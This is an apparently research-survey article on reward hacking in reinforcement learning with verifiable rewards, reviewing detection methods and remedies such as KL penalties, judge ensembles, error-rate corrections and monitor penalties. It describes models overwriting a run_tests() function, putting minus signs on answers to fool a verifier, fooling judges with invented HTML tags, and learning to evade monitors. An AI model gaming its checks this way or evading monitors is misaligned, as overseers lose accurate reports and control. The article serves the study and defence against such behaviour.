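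Detectors were fairly good at classifying the hacks they caught when those hacks involved altering or targeting tests (0.6 to 0.95), but poor at classifying types that depend on context, such as using leaked information or misusing a tool (0 to 0.4). Gupta and Joshi cite the lower range as evidence about detection, but it measures classification after detection, not the share of these hacks that detectors missed.

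The detectors often classified a hack as benign because the user in the trajectory had accepted it or the agent had disclosed it. They did better when more of the trajectories were benign, which suggests that comparing trajectories works less well as an exploit becomes more common. By the end of Wu and Tang's coding runs, nearly all of Phi-4-mini's responses were hacks, which would leave a detector few benign responses to compare them with. Adding responses from the untrained model might help, but Deshpande and colleagues did not test this.

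### How early the answer is ready

Reading a response is less useful when its written reasoning hides a shortcut. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) measure how much of its reasoning a model needs. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average proxy reward at each point. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the fraction of reasoning used.

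Suppose an honest response would earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its reasoning. Its score is 0.275. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.8 with no reasoning and 1 at every later point, for a score of 0.975. Wang and colleagues count a response as a hack if it scores above the starting model's average.

Researchers trained models on tasks with planted loopholes. In one task, the problem's ID number was the correct answer. In another, the verifier accepted any negative number, and some models reasoned normally and then put a minus sign in front of the result. Their reasoning gave almost no sign of this, but when they were forced to answer before they had finished reasoning, their answers were already negative.

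In one test with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and leaked answers, the effort score reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in code. Much larger models that read the reasoning reached about 0.7 in mathematics and less than 0.1 in code. The score can also help find unknown loopholes. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by score and had a language model compare them, and the model identified the leaked ID numbers.

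The method works only if the exploit takes less reasoning than the task. It is unreliable for multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, and for models that keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. If the starting model already hacks, the threshold is higher. A program with a subtle bug can take as much reasoning as a correct one, so the score is unlikely to reveal ordinary errors that incomplete tests miss. Wang and colleagues also expect that penalizing high scores in training would teach models to hack in ways that keep the score low.

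### Probes of internal activations

Wu and Tang showed with their shortcut score that activations can separate hacks from other responses. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a detector that runs while the model is writing. They fine-tuned one version of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They passed the activations of both through a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features at a time, and then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. The detector averages the classifier's estimates over a response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

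They tested the detector on models fine-tuned on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacks. Across three model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, measured against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning but late in Qwen's, so stopping the detector early would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

The classifier learned to tell which version of the model produced the activations, so it may partly detect other differences between the two sets of training data. The detector was scored against GPT-4o's judgments, so the scores can't show that it finds hacks that a judge reading the answers would miss. The model also learned the hacks from one dataset of examples rather than by exploiting a verifier in training. An outside auditor would need access to the model's activations to use the method.

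### KL divergence, entropy and pass@k

The quantities that are easiest to log are weak evidence of exploitation. Training aims to raise the reward, and the reward looked the same in both made-up runs. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the KL term and the length of the reasoning changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking. The KL divergence rises either way, because learning to solve problems also changes the policy.

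Entropy measures how varied a policy's responses are. It falls when the policy settles on fewer responses, whether they are right or wrong. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell. It also reports that low entropy could accompany poor accuracy on harder problems.

Measuring only single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) can miss damage from training, even when the check is exact. Suppose a model solves each of 100 problems 30% of the time. After training, it always solves 40 of them and never solves the other 60. Pass@1 has risen from 30% to 40%, but pass@8, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts, has fallen from 94% to 40%.

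Gupta and Joshi report that training on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels lowered pass@k below the untrained model's for k above 1. They also cite a study that rewarded agreement with the model's own majority answer. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and 0.7% newly learned, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose. A falling pass@k doesn't prove exploitation, because training on correct rewards can also lower it by making responses less varied. Measuring pass@k also requires a strict checker, since accepting one wrong answer among k attempts counts the problem as solved.

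### When random rewards raise accuracy

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using different rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, 24.1 points with rewards for incorrect answers, and 29.1 points with correct rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

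The result is puzzling because random rewards give correct and incorrect responses the same expected advantage, zero. J is then zero in the random-error model, so training should favor neither kind of response.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how far an update can raise the probability of a token. With a limit of 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For this model, that included writing code as part of its reasoning, which correlated with higher accuracy. According to Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, the share of responses with such code rose from about 65% to over 90%.

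Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off. They also calculate that the main part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This calculation is weaker evidence than the runs without clipping, because under random rewards the main part averages out, while a small consistent bias could accumulate over many steps.

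A rival explanation is contamination: the model may have already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning.

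Chen and colleagues argue that whether a model gains from random rewards depends more on its strength than on contamination. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained from them, while a weaker, possibly contaminated Qwen model did not. But they acknowledge that the distilled model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so this comparison can't rule out contamination as an explanation.

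Their theory has a further gap. If n of the G responses in a group are correct, random rewards cost the correct ones, on average,

$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

in total reward above the group mean. With 16 responses, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. However, this is exactly the total that an exact verifier would have given them, so correct responses still gain nothing on average. The formula helps to explain why stronger models train more smoothly but not why they improve.

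*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides evidence that random rewards can bring out an existing ability. Training with random rewards raised one OLMo 2 checkpoint's accuracy on held-out problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Each training prompt consisted of an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, followed by random tokens instead of a real problem. The outcome was very different when the instruction was removed.

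The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a better prompt, which requires no training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, a meaningless prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt, close to the gain from random rewards.

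Gupta and Joshi consider the dispute unresolved, because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. Whatever the explanation, a rising gold score doesn't show that the model learned anything from the verifier. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Gains that don't come from the verifier's feedback could also hide overoptimization. If training added 20 points by bringing out existing ability, but exploiting the verifier's flaws removed 10, the gold score would still rise by 10. A random-reward run with the same settings helps to separate these effects, as do test problems written after the model's training data was collected.

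### What papers should report

Gupta and Joshi propose a protocol for making studies comparable:

| Area | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Version, answer-extraction settings and coverage, and the separate grader used for evaluation |
| Verifier errors | Both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, the pattern of errors, and attacks on model-based verifiers |
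| Training | Gold score beside the training reward, best and final checkpoints, pass@k with pass@1, and variation between seeds |
| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-reward baselines, recent benchmarks, a contamination test, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | Accuracy of the rewards as well as of the labels the model generated |
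| Data | Audited reference answers, distillation data filtered by gold score, and released verdicts and code |

The survey identifies several common gaps, though it doesn't count how many papers omit each item. Papers rarely describe the verifier in enough detail to reproduce its errors, and those that propose a stronger verifier rarely report how often it accepts wrong answers. Of the 46 surveyed studies that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results come from a single seed.

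The protocol does not require papers to report the KL divergence from the starting model. KL is a poor way to detect overoptimization, but testing Gao and colleagues' formula on a verifier would require gold scores at several known distances from that model, and a paper could follow the whole protocol without providing them.

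## Whether remedies from reward-model training carry over

Standard remedies for reward-model overoptimization include penalizing distance from the starting model, stopping training early, combining several reward models, using a larger reward model, and retraining the reward model on new comparisons. Verifiers also allow some remedies that reward models don't, such as repairing a faulty test.

Researchers have tested most of these remedies against only one kind of verifier error, so a good result with one verifier may not apply to another. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tried a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

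### The KL penalty

Many RLVR recipes omit the KL penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) explains that the penalty slows training, may not improve the result, and keeps the policy closer to the starting model than developers want. The developers of GLM-4.5 and OLMo dropped it for these reasons, while Kimi's developers kept it to make training more stable.

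Ackermann and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty under three kinds of reward. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 policies with 1.5 billion parameters. The first row shows the share of comparisons won against reference responses, and the other rows show accuracy on GSM8K. The last column shows results for their own method, gradient regularization.

| Reward | Before training (%) | No penalty (%) | KL penalty (%) | Gradient regularization (%) |
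|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Answer checker | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge model | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

With the answer checker, the KL penalty made almost no difference, except that it lowered a half-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. With the judge, the policy trained without the penalty collapsed even though the judge was given the correct answer. The smaller policy learned to fool its judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the KL penalty helped only slightly in that case.

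Dropping the KL penalty therefore looks reasonable when the reward comes from an answer checker that seldom accepts wrong answers, but risky when it comes from a judge. These experiments don't show whether the penalty would stop a policy from exploiting incomplete tests or a grader it can alter.

Ackermann and colleagues' results provide a test of the earlier finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping. They stopped all the reward-model runs early, using the win rate on training prompts to choose when, and the penalized policy still finished 5.9 points ahead. The test is weak because they had searched for the best penalty strength and did not compare the policies at equal distances from the starting policy.

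Early stopping works only if the gold score peaks and someone measures it. In the judge runs, accuracy peaked early while the judge's score kept rising, so stopping early would have helped. It helps less in cases like the earlier coding experiments, where the gold score never declined or hacking returned suddenly.

### How much protection distance can give

Laidlaw (2025), in the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, gives a general argument for keeping a system close to a reference distribution of behaviour. He considers a proxy that correlates with the true objective within that distribution. Reward hacking occurs when pursuing the proxy takes the system outside the distribution and makes it worse at the true objective. His remedy balances the proxy reward against closeness to the reference behaviour. He reports that it beat existing methods in realistic reinforcement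 learning settings, but this is not evidence about any particular kind of verifier error.

A short calculation shows what this idea implies for a pass-or-fail check. Let r be the correlation between passing and being correct among the starting policy's responses, and let G be the gain in the pass rate, in standard deviations. Let D be the chi-squared divergence, the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the starting policy's responses. The gain in correctness, also in standard deviations, is then at least

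$$rG - \sqrt{(1-r^2)(D-G^2)}$$

If 4% of the starting policy's responses to a prompt are correct, 1% are errors that the verifier accepts, and the rest are rejected, then r is about 0.89. A policy that always passes has D of at least 19. When D is 19, the formula guarantees 80% accuracy, the same as sampling until a response passes. When D is 30, it guarantees only about 50%, and when D is 99, it guarantees nothing, because the policy may produce only accepted errors.

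That worst policy is 4.6 nats of KL divergence from the starting policy, compared with 3.0 for the policy with 80% accuracy. Policies in Wang's judge experiments moved further than 4.6 nats. A KL penalty loose enough to allow ordinary learning can therefore make collapse less likely but can't rule it out. Moya and colleagues likewise prove that regularization alone can't guarantee fewer accepted errors.

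*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies the KL penalty only to the model's predictions of the prompt's own tokens, leaving its responses free, to preserve how the model represents the task. On three tasks with exploitable rewards, hacking stayed below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. If this result holds more widely, the method would suit RLVR better than the ordinary penalty, because the policy could still learn very different responses.

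### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularization doesn't limit distance at all. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a proxy's errors often form sharp peaks, where a small change in a response, such as its formatting, changes the reward greatly but hardly affects true quality. They therefore maximize

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where R is the proxy reward, J is its average under the policy, and γ is the strength of the penalty. A large gradient means that a small change in the model's parameters would change the reward a lot.

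Applying the penalty involves computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it, and computing the gradient again on the same responses. The difference between the two gradients shows how to change the parameters to reach a flatter region. In one setup, the extra computation raised the time per update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

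The method gave the best result in every row of the table, and its advantage was largest with the judge. In the judge runs without it, the gradient grew as the true accuracy fell. With exact answers, the method raised accuracy on the MATH dataset from 54.8% to 57.6%. Ackermann and colleagues describe the 54.8% score as a kind of hacking, because the unregularized policy improved on easy questions while getting worse on hard ones. That is a loose use of the term, since the reward on those questions still went to correct answers.

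Periodically replacing the reference model with the latest policy, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, may work in a similar way. With a reward model, these resets raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% but did not improve a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy. In theory, i resets have the same optimum as a single penalty 1/i as strong, but in practice no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to the flatter regions that the policy reaches between resets.

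The main risk is a region where the reward is flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage hacking in such a region, though they saw no such case. An overwritten test function could be an example, because every program passes and small changes to the program don't change the reward. Nobody has reported testing the method on an overwritten test function.

### Combining several judges

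An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for example by taking the lowest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) proposed this method. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2024) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble shared some errors.

Judge models have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine leading judges made such similar mistakes that they provided only about as much information as two independent ones. The formula used earlier for correlated errors in GRPO groups gives this result when the correlation is about 0.44. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.3 independent ones.

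More careful ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Another method, which models the judges' shared biases, beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two short strings known to fool judges. Gupta and Joshi note that neither study used its method as a training reward. Training could make the problem worse, because a policy gets the most reward from responses that fool all the judges at once.

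When checkers can only accept or reject, the rule for combining their verdicts determines which kind of error is reduced. Requiring every checker to accept a response means fewer incorrect responses are accepted, but more correct ones are rejected. Requiring only one checker to accept it does the reverse. A developer therefore has to know which kind of error is the problem before choosing a rule.

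### More accurate verifiers

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments, and larger judges usually do too. More accurate answer checkers have made less difference. Gupta and Joshi report three attempts to reduce the number of correct answers that rules reject:

- TinyV, a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters, rechecks only the answers that the rule has rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and lengthened each training step by 6%.
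- Another combination of a rule and a model added 2.3 points but took 25.7% more training time.
- xVerify classified answers far more accurately than math-verify, the rule-based library, but added only 0.8 points when it supplied the reward.

The gains are small partly because a policy can learn to avoid having its correct answers rejected, which leaves a better checker less to correct. In the xVerify study, policies learned to put their answers in a box that math-verify could recognize. These studies tested the rejection of correct responses, and Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's rate of accepting wrong answers is unreported. If TinyV overturns a correct rejection, it accepts a wrong answer, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

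Accuracy has a clearer effect at the extremes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training with judges that were 81% accurate or less made a policy worse than it was at the start, while training with judges that were 92% accurate or more improved it.

### Correcting for known error rates

A pass-or-fail verifier with random errors can be described by two numbers, which makes a new remedy possible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use estimates of these numbers to correct each training update. Let v be the verdict (1 or 0), a the rate at which the verifier accepts wrong responses, and m the rate at which it rejects correct ones. Their backward correction replaces the reward with

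$$\hat{r} = \frac{v-a}{1-a-m}$$

With a = 10% and m = 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, as it would be with an exact verifier. The denominator is Youden's index J, so the corrected reward becomes very noisy when J is small.

The forward correction needs only m. It weights the update from each accepted response by m and the update from each rejected one by m − 1, which gives 0.2 and −0.8 in this example. The average weight is now 0 for correct responses and −0.7 for wrong ones. Training mostly makes wrong responses less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

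To estimate m during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of the responses the rule rejects to TinyV. Suppose the rule accepts 400 responses and rejects 600, and TinyV accepts 10 of 60 sampled rejections. That implies the rule wrongly rejected about 100 of the 600, so m is about 100/500, or 20%.

With a real rule-based checker, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Simply rewarding the answers that TinyV restored did worse than the original rule for three of the four.

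The gains were much larger with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. The untrained model scored 20.3%, the uncorrected run 17.6%, the backward correction 31.2% and the forward correction 31.9%. The forward correction was also less sensitive to a wrong estimate of the error rate.

It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from correcting the errors. The forward weight is the verdict minus a constant, 1 − m, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected direction of the update. In the random-error model, updates based on uncorrected verdicts already point in the right direction on average.

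GRPO's normalization would cancel the backward correction, so Cai and colleagues pass the corrected values directly to the update. Bypassing the normalization could itself improve training. Their main comparison doesn't include an uncorrected run that also bypasses it, so it can't separate the two effects.

In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri and colleagues develop a related correction that is exact for Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and approximate for GRPO. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics, with reward models whose error rates the researchers had estimated on labelled examples.

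Both corrections rely on average error rates, which don't help when errors are specific to particular problems. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong reference answers that matched the model's mistakes, even with the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable error. If a policy learned a phrase that always passed the verifier, a backward correction based on the old error rates would keep rewarding the phrase.

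### Repairing tests between runs

A verifier can be repaired after its failures are found, much as a reward model can be retrained on fresh comparisons. For tests, this can be inexpensive. Gupta and Joshi report that Chuyifei Zhang found that repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the accepted errors. They also cite Rajan's automated procedure, which repaired 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

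Repairing a test permanently fixes only the faults that someone has found, whereas a retrained reward model can become unreliable again as the policy changes. These results come from rescoring programs or repeating attacks, so they don't show how much a policy would gain from training on the repaired tests.

Repairing a judge is closer to retraining a reward model. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by Li and colleagues in which policies learned to fool a judge, mostly with empty responses. The researchers then fine-tuned the judge on short strings known to fool it. This cut the average number of accepted errors during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses they had seen on two datasets. A new search still found strings that the repaired judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a longer run or a stronger policy might need another round of repair.

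### Penalizing the hacks that a monitor finds

Developers can also leave the faulty verifier in place and add a monitor to detect reward hacking. *Steering RL Training* (2025) compares several ways of using such a monitor. Wong, Engels and Nanda expanded this post into the paper *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026).

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 992 medium and hard LeetCode problems for 200 steps of GRPO, with three random seeds for each condition. According to the prompt, a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the program, but the model could replace that function by defining its own version. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time. With no intervention, it learned to use the loophole after 80 to 100 steps and ended up hacking on 79% of the test problems.

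The researchers tried two responses to a flagged program. One subtracted a penalty equal to the reward for a correct solution, and the other, called screening, removed the program from the update. With a perfect monitor, the penalty held the hacking rate to about 0%, and screening held it to 0.9%. The models trained with each method also solved more problems than a model trained without the loophole, which the researchers could not explain.

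Imperfect monitors gave less predictable results. Hacking usually either stayed low or rose to 40–60%. Across all the monitors, it exceeded 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. A probe of the model's activations was right about 80% of the time, and the penalty runs that used it ended with no hacking. An artificial monitor with 90% accuracy did worse. Hacking averaged 15% across its three runs because one of them had a high rate of hacking.

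The size of the penalty helps to explain that failure. A successful hack earned 3.5 and a program that merely had the right format earned 0.5. Suppose the monitor flags a share d of hacks and a share f of other programs. With a penalty P, hacking earns less than failing only if

$$P > \frac{3}{d-f}$$

Here d − f is the monitor's own Youden index. If the 90% monitor was equally accurate on hacks and other programs, the penalty had to exceed 3.75, but the researchers set it to 3. They suggest raising it to 4. At 70% accuracy, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5, and an honest correct solution would then lose at least 2.25 on average. This fits their finding that the model learned less about coding when the monitor was less accurate.

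They also tried inoculation prompting, which means instructing the model to use the hack during training and removing the instruction afterwards. It gave modest protection that varied greatly between runs.

A monitor is a second verifier, so a policy can learn to exploit its errors too. In the runs where hacking emerged, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, the model's responses grew much longer, and the judge monitoring them was less accurate on long responses. The post's evidence comes from one exploitable error and one small model, although the later paper adds a medical-conversation task that partly rewards flattery.

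Wong and Engels (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, confirm that policies can learn to evade even highly accurate monitors. They also find that adding easier problems to the training set, which requires no monitor, can reduce hacking. This finding is consistent with Wu and Tang's evidence that models return to hacking when honest solutions rarely earn a reward.
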